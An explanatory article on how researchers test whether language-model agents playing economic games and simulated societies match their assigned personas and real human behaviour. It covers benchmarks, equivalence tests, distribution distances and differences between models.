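# Fidelity of language-model agents in simulated games and societies

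## How language-model simulations work and what fidelity means

A language-model simulation is a computer experiment in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plays the part of people. Researchers place many simulated participants, called language-model agents, in a game, a market or a social network, record what each one does, and draw conclusions about human behaviour. Every decision an agent makes comes from a language model reading a prompt, which is the text that the researcher's program sends to the model. The part of the prompt that sets out who the agent is or what it wants is called the persona. Whether the conclusions hold depends on fidelity, which is how closely the agents' behaviour follows a chosen standard. The standard can be the role in the prompt or the behaviour of real people, and an agent can meet one without meeting the other.

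The method grew out of agent-based modelling, in which a programmer specifies many individual agents, lets them interact and observes the collective patterns that result. According to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), this approach entered social science in the early 1970s with Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, grew quickly in the 1990s and stalled after 2010, partly because critics saw the agents' rules as little more than the modeller's intuitions. Language models offered a replacement for these hand-written rules. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed treating a model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. The economist gives the model money, information and preferences, then observes what it does in a scenario. The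 same year, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a small game town. The researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the agents spread the invitation and several attended. The study judged the agents on whether their behaviour was believable, which is an easier standard to meet than accuracy.

### One round, step by step

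In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) re-ran a large human experiment with language models as the players. They published their prompts and program logic in full, which makes the study a convenient example. In one version, 625 players sit on a grid, with about four neighbours each. Every round, each player picks GREEN or BROWN, and the choice applies to all of that player's neighbours. Two neighbours who both pick GREEN earn 7 units each. If one picks GREEN and the other picks BROWN, the BROWN player earns 10 and the GREEN player earns nothing. If both pick BROWN, neither earns anything. The game is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, with GREEN as cooperation and BROWN as defection. The researchers kept the colours so that the model would be less likely to recognise the game from its usual vocabulary.

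The round begins when the program writes a prompt for each agent. In the first round, the prompt contains a role (a volunteer in a social experiment), a goal (to maximise its own earnings), the payoff table and two worked examples. It also contains instructions carried over from the human version, including the twenty-second limit for clicking a button. A parenthesis in the prompt falsely describes the neighbours as humans, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that this wording substantially affected behaviour.

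The program then queries the model separately for each agent, so no agent sees what another has chosen in the same round. Two agents with identical prompts can still answer differently because the model picks its words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Because all 625 agents run on the same model with nearly the same prompt, any differences between them must come from that randomness, their place in the network, or what their neighbours did.

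The reply must follow a fixed format, with one field for the colour and one for a free-text reason. Code called a parser trims stray text, repairs missing brackets and extracts the colour as the action. If the parser fails, the program prompts the model again, up to ten times. If all of those attempts fail, the program records GREEN.

That default counts every unreadable answer as cooperation. Formatting errors were most frequent in the first round, so a model that made more of them would have seemed more cooperative at the start than it was. The model behind the main results made no such errors. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar problem in a game where agents try to agree on a name. The program replaced an unreadable reply with the first name on the list, and every agent saw the same list in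 the same order, so apparent agreement could have come from the list itself. In a follow-up run, Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each agent and made the fallback random. Anyone judging a simulation can ask how many replies failed and what the program replaced them with.

Once every agent has an action, the program computes the payoffs by arithmetic, without using the language model. An agent that chose GREEN beside three GREENs and one BROWN earns 3 × 7 = 21. If it had chosen BROWN, it would have earned 30.

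The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers only what the program writes into its next prompt. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave each agent only the last round's choices and earnings, both its own and its neighbours'. In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a sample prompt for round seven of a ten-round game lists the moves from all six earlier rounds. Park and colleagues stored each agent's whole experience as a running text, retrieved entries by how recent, relevant and important they were, and had the model condense them into general conclusions and daily plans. These are different experiments even when the rules of the game are identical, because an agent that sees only the last round cannot hold a betrayal against someone three rounds later.

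The program then starts the next round with the new summary. The order of events is simple in a game with simultaneous moves, but in a simulated social network someone has to decide who posts first, who sees the post and what the ranking algorithm promotes. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that such choices can dominate the outcome even though they look like implementation details.

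### The games and what people do in them

Most tests of fidelity use a handful of games from experimental economics, because human results for these games are available as numbers. The table gives each game's rules, the standard prediction, and what people actually do. The standard prediction assumes that all players care only about their own earnings, reason perfectly, and know this about each other. Bin Tareaf collected most of the human figures from published experiments and meta-analyses.

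| Game | Rules | Standard prediction | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect, for ten rounds. Both cooperate: 3 each. Both defect: 1 each. One defects alone: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other. | Defect in every round | Cooperation in roughly 0.20 to 0.50 of choices, declining over the rounds |
| Public goods | Four players receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. | Contribute nothing | Contributions start near half and decline |
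| Ultimatum | A proposer offers part of 100 points. The responder accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. | Offer the minimum; accept any positive amount | Mean offer about 0.40 of the pie; responders reject about 0.16 of offers |
| Dictator | One player divides a sum. The other has no say. | Give nothing | Mean gift about 0.28 |
| Trust | A sender passes on any part of an endowment, the amount triples, and the receiver returns any part. | Return nothing, so send nothing | Senders pass on about 0.50; receivers return about 0.37 of what is available |
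| Two-thirds beauty contest | Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100. The closest to two-thirds of the average wins. | 0 | Mean first guess about 37 |
| 11–20 money request | Each of two players asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more for asking exactly one less than the other. | A mixture, with 15 and 16 most likely | Most common choice 17 |
| Naming game | Players meet in random pairs, propose names from a shared list and score when the names match. | Any shared name is stable | A convention forms; a committed minority of 21 to 25% overturns it |

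The prediction for the repeated dilemma rests on backward induction. In the tenth and last round, defection earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round for punishment, so both players defect. Nothing done in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. People do not play this way, and how much they cooperate varies a good deal. The range of 0.20 to 0.50 comes from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), people played the whole repeated game thirty times under four combinations of payoffs and length. By the thirtieth game, average cooperation was 7% in one combination and 52% in another.

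Experience may also explain why sources disagree about human cooperation in the last round. Affonso puts it at 10 to 20%, whereas Embrey and colleagues say that in most earlier experiments it was near zero or soon fell to low levels. In their own experiment, it was 14 to 26% the first time people played and 0 to 9% the thirtieth time. An agent that starts each game with an empty memory looks more like a first-time player, so the higher figures are probably the fairer comparison, although its training text may well describe many such games.

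In the public goods game, a contributor loses 0.6 of every token put in while the group gains 0.6, so a selfish player is predicted to contribute nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline in people's contributions over repeated rounds to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but want to put in somewhat less than the others. Low contributions in one round then lead to lower contributions in the next. Some experiments add a stage in which players can pay to reduce each other's earnings, and in human groups this raises contributions.

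Researchers use the beauty contest and the money request game to measure how many steps ahead a player reasons. Teo (2026) describes the first in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. A player who expects guesses to average 50 picks two-thirds of that, 33, and one who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Human guesses cluster near 37, which suggests that people reason one or two steps ahead at most.

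In the money request game, asking for 20 guarantees 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so the two requests are equally good when that chance is 5%. Repeating the calculation for lower requests gives predicted chances of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. People favour 17, which is three steps of undercutting from 20.

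In the naming game, standard theory does not predict which name players will settle on, because any name works once everyone uses it. A committed minority is a group of players who always propose a rival name, whatever their partners say. Language models also form conventions, but researchers dispute whether this reflects negotiation or recall of the published experiments.

Bin Tareaf points out that two of these human figures, the distribution of money requests and the tipping threshold, each come from a single experiment, and that most of the participants behind all the figures were university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

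### Role fidelity and human fidelity

Role fidelity is how closely an agent's behavior matches its persona or assigned role. Human fidelity is how closely it matches what people do in the same situation. Horton and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes the two, using dictator games in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money. They gave some agents a one-line persona, such as someone who cares only about the total payoff of both players.

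In one of these games, the first option was an equal split, with 400 for each player, and the second gave a larger total. GPT-4o agents given the persona of someone who cares about the total took the second option every time. This matched the persona, so role fidelity was perfect. A simulation using only these agents would have predicted that no one takes the equal split, but 52% of the human players in the original experiment did.

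Removing the persona did not make any of the four models match the human players, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training text. Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices, and the other three leaned towards the largest total payoff. There is therefore no reason to treat an agent without a persona as an average person.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by matching human behavior on average while ignoring its instructions. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to care only about its own payoff, and it gives away 28% of its money in a dictator game, the same as the human mean. That agent is useless for comparing selfish with generous populations.

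Much of the early evidence for realism concerned how well agents played their roles. Park and colleagues interviewed their agents to see whether they stayed in character, remembered events and made sensible plans. Larooij and Törnberg found that many later studies relied only on subjective judgments of believability. Li and Tao argue that a convincing transcript can do harm by leading researchers to trust a decision process they have never tested. An agent may explain its choice as a voter or a patient would but respond to incentives differently. Role fidelity is still useful. If agents reliably follow simple personas, a researcher can mix them in proportions that resemble a human population, though those proportions have to come from human data.

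### Four levels of agreement

Human fidelity has several components. The results of a repeated game can form a grid, with a row for each player, a column for each round, and a 1 if the player cooperated in that round or a 0 if not. The mean of the whole grid is the average level of cooperation. Each row's mean is one player's propensity to cooperate, and the variation among row means is the spread between individuals. The column means show how cooperation changes over time. The decision rule is the chance that a player cooperates, given its own move and the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round.

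Populations can have the same average cooperation rate even when their members behave very differently. Three populations of 100 players could each average 0.40 over 50 rounds. In the first, 40 people always cooperate and 60 never do. In the second, everybody tosses the same weighted coin each round. In the third, everybody cooperates for twenty rounds and then stops for good. The standard deviation of players' individual cooperation rates is about 0.49 in the first population, 0.07 in the second and zero in the third. Removing the ten least cooperative players and running the game again would raise average cooperation to 0.44 in the first population but would not be expected to change it in the other two. Larooij and Törnberg note that, in agent-based models generally, several different individual mechanisms can produce the same collective pattern, so reproducing the pattern does not identify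 the mechanism.

The average is the easiest level to match, partly because researchers can select for it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models and kept the one whose cooperation came closest to the human data. On the grid network, it cooperated in 29% of choices, compared with 37% for people. A model that matches the average well in one condition may still get the difference between two conditions wrong. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 100-round games against either a fixed opponent or a shuffled series of opponents. People cooperated more when the opponent stayed the same, but the models cooperated slightly less, so a researcher using those models to predict the effect of keeping partners together would have got its direction wrong.

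The spread of human behavior is harder to match than the average. In the same grid experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the standard deviation of individual propensities was 0.170 among people and 0.069 among agents. One of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen2.5-14B, made ultimatum offers averaging 0.40 of the pie, the same as the human mean. Its average was identical to two decimal places across runs, which leaves little room for differences in generosity between individuals.

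When conditions change, a simulation's results depend on its agents' decision rule. In the human grid experiment, people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Simulated agents that had defected in the previous round showed the reverse pattern, becoming less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Yet overall cooperation among the agents still fell early and then levelled off, much as it had among people.

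A simulation can match people's initial behavior but not how it changes over time. In Bin Tareaf's public goods games, eight of eleven models matched people's first-round contributions within a margin fixed in advance. None matched people's contributions in the tenth round, when seven of the eleven were contributing more than at the start. Averaging over the rounds can hide this failure. If human contributions fell linearly from 50% of the endowment to 15%, an agent that always contributed a third would nearly match the human average but miss the decline.

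## Choosing human data and a measure of agreement

Researchers can test a simulation only against what was recorded in their human data. If the data consist of one average, they can't check the spread between individuals, the change over rounds or the decision rule, however many agents take part. The choice of a human benchmark (the recorded human result that the simulation has to match) therefore comes before the choice of a model.

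### Single experiments, meta-analyses and individual records

The most closely controlled comparison repeats one human experiment under the same rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the networks from the original study and, for the condition in which players' neighbours changed every round, the recorded sequence of connections. In such a design, a gap between agents and people cannot come from a different network or different payoffs. But one experiment has only one pool of participants, so the agents are also judged on how well they match any peculiarities of that group.

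A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, depends less on any one group of people. But it also averages over different instructions, stakes and countries, so a simulation of one particular set-up may differ from the average without being inaccurate. This averaging is a bigger problem when behaviour depends heavily on the payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperate at a rate of 0.45 fall inside the pooled human range of 0.20 to 0.50, even if people facing the same payoffs would cooperate at a rate of 0.25.

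Bin Tareaf built a test suite, SILICA, on published summaries of this kind. It has five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with and without punishment, a set of one-shot bargaining games (ultimatum, dictator and trust), the 11–20 money request game and the naming game. Twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card. Nearly every model completed 30 runs of the standard version of each repeated game, differing only in the random seeds that control pairing, order and the model's word choice, and six runs of 50 games each in the one-shot games. Most of the other runs change the wording, the personas or the payoffs. Like the money request and tipping figures, SILICA's benchmark for the effect of punishment on contributions comes from a single experiment. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that matching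 a published mean is a weaker test than matching a distribution of individual human decisions.

That stronger test needs a record of each decision by each person. The grid experiment's data include these records, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues could compare the spread of cooperation and the response to neighbours as well as the average. The number of decisions per person matters too. If each person chose only once, the records give a distribution of choices, but nobody can tell from them whether people differ from one another in a lasting way or whether each person's choice varies from day to day.

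Researchers who build agents from real people's traits need trait data and choices from the same people. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) took its trait data from one group and its ultimatum game results from another. A researcher can use such data to compare two populations, but cannot check whether an agent with a given person's traits makes that person's choices.

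Even perfect records of individuals do not allow perfect prediction, because people are inconsistent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later study by Park and colleagues handled this. Park's group interviewed 1,000 people, built an agent from each interview and asked both the person and the agent survey questions. Each person answered again two weeks later. The researchers then divided the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency and reported a result of 85% for one large survey. The share of answers the agents got right was lower than that. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, an agent scoring 85% on this measure would have matched 68% of their answers.

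### Whose behaviour the benchmark records

Most of the standard figures come from students, who are a narrow sample of humanity. Bin Tareaf notes that cross-cultural studies find substantial variation in these benchmarks, most clearly in ultimatum offers and rejections. An agent that offers 0.50 of the pie, rather than the students' 0.40, may still match people somewhere else. So a mismatch with the students does not show that a model is unlike people in general, and a match gives little support to a simulation of, say, rural households in a country where nobody ran the experiment.

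The human figures can also be wrong. Bin Tareaf found that two cells of the human distribution for the money request game had been copied incorrectly, and recalculated every distance from the published table. A mistake like this affects all the models, so comparing them with each other will not reveal it. Researchers can also misread the units. In the trust game, receivers return 0.37 of the tripled amount. If a sender passes on 50 points, the receiver holds 150 and returns about 55. A researcher who takes 0.37 as a share of the amount sent would expect about 18 and would fail agents that behave as people do. Bin Tareaf's remedy is to publish each benchmark as data, with its source, so that others can check it.

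### Fixing the target and the tolerance before the runs

A researcher who sees the results before settling on a method has a lot of room to find agreement. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured this flexibility using 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. Cummins simulated these people with nine models, varying the randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately, for a total of 252 defensible combinations. Cummins checked whether each combination ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the distribution of scores, and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires. Combinations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another.

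In a second study, Cummins re-ran a published simulation with 66 alternative configurations. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so researchers using the same method could have reported either failure or success, depending on the configuration. These simulations used questionnaires. Researchers simulating a repeated game must also choose, for example, how many rounds the agent remembers and how the program handles unreadable replies.

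Researchers can guard against this by writing down the outcome, the human figure, the measure, the tolerance and the rule for choosing the model before running anything. Bin Tareaf deposited the analysis plan, human figures and code publicly at 07:02 UTC on 15 August 2026, and the first run in the released record began about three hours later. The plan fixed the tolerances at 0.05 for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 0.07 for the trust game and 0.10 for public goods contributions, all as shares of the amount at stake. It did not include the scheme that Bin Tareaf later used to grade the strength of claims. Such a timestamp shows that the tolerances were set before the released runs, but not whether a researcher had already tried the models informally.

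The tolerance, or margin, needs its own justification. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest difference that would matter, using a theory or an analysis of costs and benefits where possible. In medicine, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that patients with back pain begin to say they feel "slightly better" when their rating falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a smaller difference between two treatments may not matter to them. Where no such grounds exist, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect, though readers should treat that margin as a reflection of the researcher's budget.

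The margin for a simulation should depend on how the result will be used. SILICA's margin of 0.10 in the public goods game equals 2 tokens out of 20. That may be close enough for describing how generously groups start, but it is too loose for predicting the effect of a policy expected to change contributions by one token, because the permitted error is twice the effect. In that case, it is better to measure the difference in contributions with and without the policy, and compare that difference between people and agents.

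### Testing whether two averages are close enough

Many studies check only agreement in direction, counting a simulation as successful if an effect has the same sign as in people and is statistically significant in both. Hullman and colleagues describe the largest test of this kind, in which Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings, because most published findings are significant effects.

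A statistically insignificant difference between agents and people does not show that they behave alike, although it is often used to argue that they do. A significance test assumes there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption, and a small or noisy study may not provide enough evidence even when the difference is large. If non-significance counted as agreement, a researcher could improve the apparent agreement by running fewer simulations. Suppose five runs give an average contribution of 0.70 of the endowment, with a standard deviation of 0.30, against a human benchmark of 0.50. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.21), but the 90% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.09 to 0.49. This range includes both agents that match people and agents that contribute nearly everything.

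An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the agents pass only if the data rule this out in both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests, calculates two numbers:

t₁ = (M − H + ε) / (s / √n)

t₂ = (M − H − ε) / (s / √n)

Here M is the agents' mean, H is the human benchmark, ε is the margin, s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. The standard error, s / √n, measures how far the mean is likely to be off by chance. At the usual 5% level with 30 runs, the agents pass if t₁ is at least 1.70 and t₂ is at most −1.70. Equivalently, they pass if the 90% confidence interval for M − H lies between −ε and ε.

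Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models in SILICA, shows both outcomes. In the first round of the public goods game, it contributed an average of 0.57 of its endowment over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The human benchmark is 0.50, and the margin is 0.10.

- The difference is 0.57 − 0.50 = 0.07.
- The standard error is 0.02 / √30, or about 0.0037.
- t₁ is 0.17 / 0.0037, or about 47, and t₂ is −0.03 / 0.0037, or about −8.
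- The 90% confidence interval is about 0.064 to 0.076, which lies inside the margin, so the model passes.

In the last round, the model contributed 0.79 of its tokens (standard deviation 0.09), or about 16 out of 20. The human benchmark is 0.15, or 3 out of 20. The difference is 0.64, with an interval from about 0.61 to 0.67, so the model fails by a wide margin.

An ordinary significance test would also have rejected the first-round match, since a difference of 0.07 is about 19 standard errors from zero. This doesn't contradict the match because, as Lakens explains, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The 30 runs varied so little that the test could detect even a slight difference.

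Passing is limited evidence that a model behaves like people. Qwen2.5-7B also passed in the first round, with an average of 0.40, which to two decimal places is the edge of the margin. The two models differ by 0.17 of the endowment, or more than 3 tokens, yet both count as equivalent to people. The standard error reflects only the randomness of one model answering one prompt. More runs will shrink it without showing what another model or another wording would have done.

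The calculation also treats the human benchmark as exact, but it is an estimate from a limited number of people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes an equivalence test that accounts for uncertainty in the human benchmark. For a comparison of two means, the standard error becomes √(s²/n + v²/m), where v is the standard deviation among the human groups and m is the number of groups. If the benchmark of 0.50 came from 24 groups with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for Qwen2.5-14B's first-round difference would widen to about 0.02 to 0.12, and the model would no longer pass.

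Running more simulations cannot make up for a shortage of human participants. Lakens calculates that when two groups are truly identical, a test needs 70 participants per group for an 80% chance of showing that their means are equivalent within half a standard deviation. Narrowing that margin to a tenth of a standard deviation raises the requirement to 1,713 per group.

### Comparing whole distributions

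Suppose half the people in a public goods game contribute 0 tokens and half contribute 20, while every agent contributes 10. Both groups average 10 tokens, so an equivalence test on the means would pass the agents even though no agent behaves like any of the people. Two other measures detect the difference.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of people and agents, the researcher sorts both sets of values from lowest to highest, pairs them off and averages the gaps:

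W = (1/N) × Σ |h(k) − a(k)|

Here h(k) is the k-th lowest human value, a(k) is the k-th lowest agent value and N is the number of pairs. In the example, each agent value differs from its paired human value by 10 tokens, so W is 10 tokens. When the two groups differ in size, the researcher compares values at the same percentile instead.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

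D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of people who contributed x tokens or fewer, and G(x) is the same share among agents. At 5 tokens, F is 0.5 because half the people gave nothing, and G is 0 because every agent gave more than 5. At 15 tokens, F is still 0.5 and G is 1. D is the largest gap between F and G, which is 0.5.

Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) explain how these measures are related in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*. One compares values at a given percentile, and the other compares percentiles at a given value. The difference matters in practice when different groups of agents are compared with the same human population, in which half the people give 0 and half give 20.

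| Agents' contributions | Mean | Wasserstein distance | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 10 | 10 | 10 tokens | 0.50 |
| Half give 1, half give 19 | 10 | 1 token | 0.50 |
| 45% give 0, 55% give 20 | 11 | 1 token | 0.05 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the same in the first two rows because it does not depend on how far apart the values are. The Wasserstein distance is the same in the last two because many small errors can add up to the same distance as a few large ones. The Wasserstein distance is usually more informative for contributions and offers, where a small error is better than a large one. Neither measure suits choices without a natural order, such as the names in a naming game. Researchers can compare those with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for each option.

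If the data record only one choice per person, to cooperate or defect, both distances reduce to the difference between two cooperation rates and add nothing to a comparison of means. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues instead calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated and measured the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of those shares.

Unlike an equivalence test, a distance has no pass mark. Two random halves of one human sample will differ somewhat, and the distance between them gives a rough floor for the distance agents could achieve with the same number of observations. Interpreting a distance also requires knowing its scale. Bin Tareaf divides the Wasserstein distance in the money request game by 9, the width of the range from 11 to 20, so the best model's score of 0.062 means that its requests were off by a little over half a point on average.

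The choice of human data also depends on what the agents' distribution represents. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that a researcher can treat repeated answers from a language model as one individual's varying behaviour or as draws from a population. The comparisons in the table use the population interpretation. A researcher who means the model to stand for one typical person needs to compare it with repeated choices by individuals.

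### Comparing results over time

For repeated games, the simplest approach is to average the choices in each round and compare the two resulting series. If H(t) is the human average in round t, A(t) is the agents' average and T is the number of rounds, then the mean absolute error is

MAE = (1/T) × Σ |H(t) − A(t)|

and the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, is

RMSE = √[(1/T) × Σ (H(t) − A(t))²]

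Both measure whether the agents are at the right level. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, regardless of level. A researcher can calculate it from the averages themselves or from the changes between one round and the next. Suppose human contributions over four rounds are 10, 8, 7 and 3 tokens:

| Agents' contributions | MAE | RMSE | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
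|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 14, 13, 9 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 | 2.5 | undefined | undefined |
| 10, 9, 5, 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.88 | −0.76 |

The agents in the first row follow the human pattern perfectly but give 6 tokens too many in every round. The agents in the second row never change how much they give, yet their error is much smaller. In the third row, the error is low and the levels correlate well, but only because both series decline. The agents' contributions drop most in a round when people barely changed theirs. Any two declining series will correlate to some degree, so a high correlation of levels is weak evidence on its own.

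Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series to judge whether an error was unusual. They drew the values at random from the human averages, which removes any order over time. Their test flags both unusually large and unusually small errors, so an asterisk beside an error in their results does not by itself mean good agreement.

### Why believability ratings are weak evidence

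Instead of any of these measures, many researchers ask people whether the agents seem human. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations with interacting agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main form of validation. In some cases the judge was a language model, which makes the validation circular.

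Human judges have a different weakness. They may be convinced by behavior that isn't typical of people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Jones and Bergen in which each judge talked to a person and a program and decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases. They would choose a perfect copy of a person only about half the time, so they were evidently responding to something other than likeness to the people in the test.

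Replacing the judges with a formula does not necessarily help. In one version of the test, the researcher draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and the answer more common among people wins. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that Mei and colleagues used this kind of measure and found that language models' answers in economic games were, on average, more typical of people than people's own answers. An agent can get this result without ever varying its answer. If 30% of people give 0 tokens, 40% give 10 and 30% give 20, an agent that always gives 10 wins 60% of the comparisons and ties the rest.

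Ratings can still catch a simulation that is obviously broken, and they may be the right measure for a game or training exercise meant to be convincing. For research, Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations have to be compared with human data on the behaviour under study. If a simulation is meant to show how a ranking algorithm affects a social network, the researcher needs human data on what users share, whom they follow and how they respond to what the algorithm shows them. Realistic posts are little help in judging that effect.

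## Choosing the model that plays the agents

The choice of a language model to play the people is an assumption about how people make decisions, just as a hand-written rule is in an older agent-based model, and it can determine the result by itself. In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that agents running on Qwen3-4B never cooperated, while agents running on Qwen3-8B always did, even though the same laboratory made both models and the agents had the same rules, payoffs and prompts.

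Two of SILICA's twelve models cooperated in fewer than 10% of choices and the other ten in at least 73%, so none fell within the human range of 20 to 50%. Pooling the models would not have brought the result into that range, since their average was 78%. Bin Tareaf concludes that a result from one model is not evidence about language-model agents in general.

With a spread this wide, a researcher who tries several models may well find one that matches people by luck. The closest of the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried was 8 percentage points below the human cooperation rate of 37%. If nine models' rates were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, the chance that at least one would land within 8 points of the human rate would be 1 − 0.84⁹, or about 79%. A match used to choose the model is therefore weak evidence that the model resembles people. Better evidence comes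 from results that played no part in the choice, such as the spread between individuals or behaviour in a second condition.

The difference between two conditions also depends on the model. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, shuffling opponents reduced people's cooperation from 56.1% to 28.5%, but reduced Gemma's only from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

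A comparison between models can depend on a setting the researcher barely considered, such as how many past rounds the agents see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tests models on the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum of money and the one who claims less gains at the other's expense. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time at every history length. Llama-4-Scout cooperated every time at one length but in only 0.2% of choices at another, so the two models could look identical or nearly opposite depending on the length chosen.

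### Size and generation

SILICA includes seven models from the Qwen family, which allow a rough test of whether larger or newer models are better stand-ins for people. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are successive generations.

| | Cooperation in the repeated dilemma | Public goods, first round | Public goods, last round | Ultimatum offer | Distance from people in the 11–20 game |
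|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.062 |

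The best case for using a larger model comes from the 11–20 money request game. Within Qwen3, each larger model makes choices closer to people's, and the 32B model's choices are the closest of any model in the study. But in Qwen2.5, the larger model's choices in the same game are further from people's than the smaller model's.

The public goods results are harder to interpret. Bin Tareaf treats the fall in Qwen3's last-round contributions, from everything to nothing, as a move away from human behavior. Yet the 32B model's 0.00 is the closest of the four to the human 0.15. That model contributes very little from the start, whereas people begin at about half. The 14B model begins at exactly half and stays there. A researcher could call either model the more human, depending on which round they compare.

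Behavior does not change in a consistent direction across model generations either. In successive Qwen models with 7B or 8B parameters, cooperation rises from 0.07 to 1.00 and stays there, while the average offer in the ultimatum game rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.22.

The commercial models Affonso tested changed just as much between versions. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso describes the OpenAI decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The decline between the Mini models is eightfold, which is still enough to undermine a project that switches versions halfway through.

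### Models that agree with each other

Affonso's study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games that called for competition or coordination, with coordination rates from 0.62 to 0.85 and scores on a competitiveness index from 0.28 to 0.38. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

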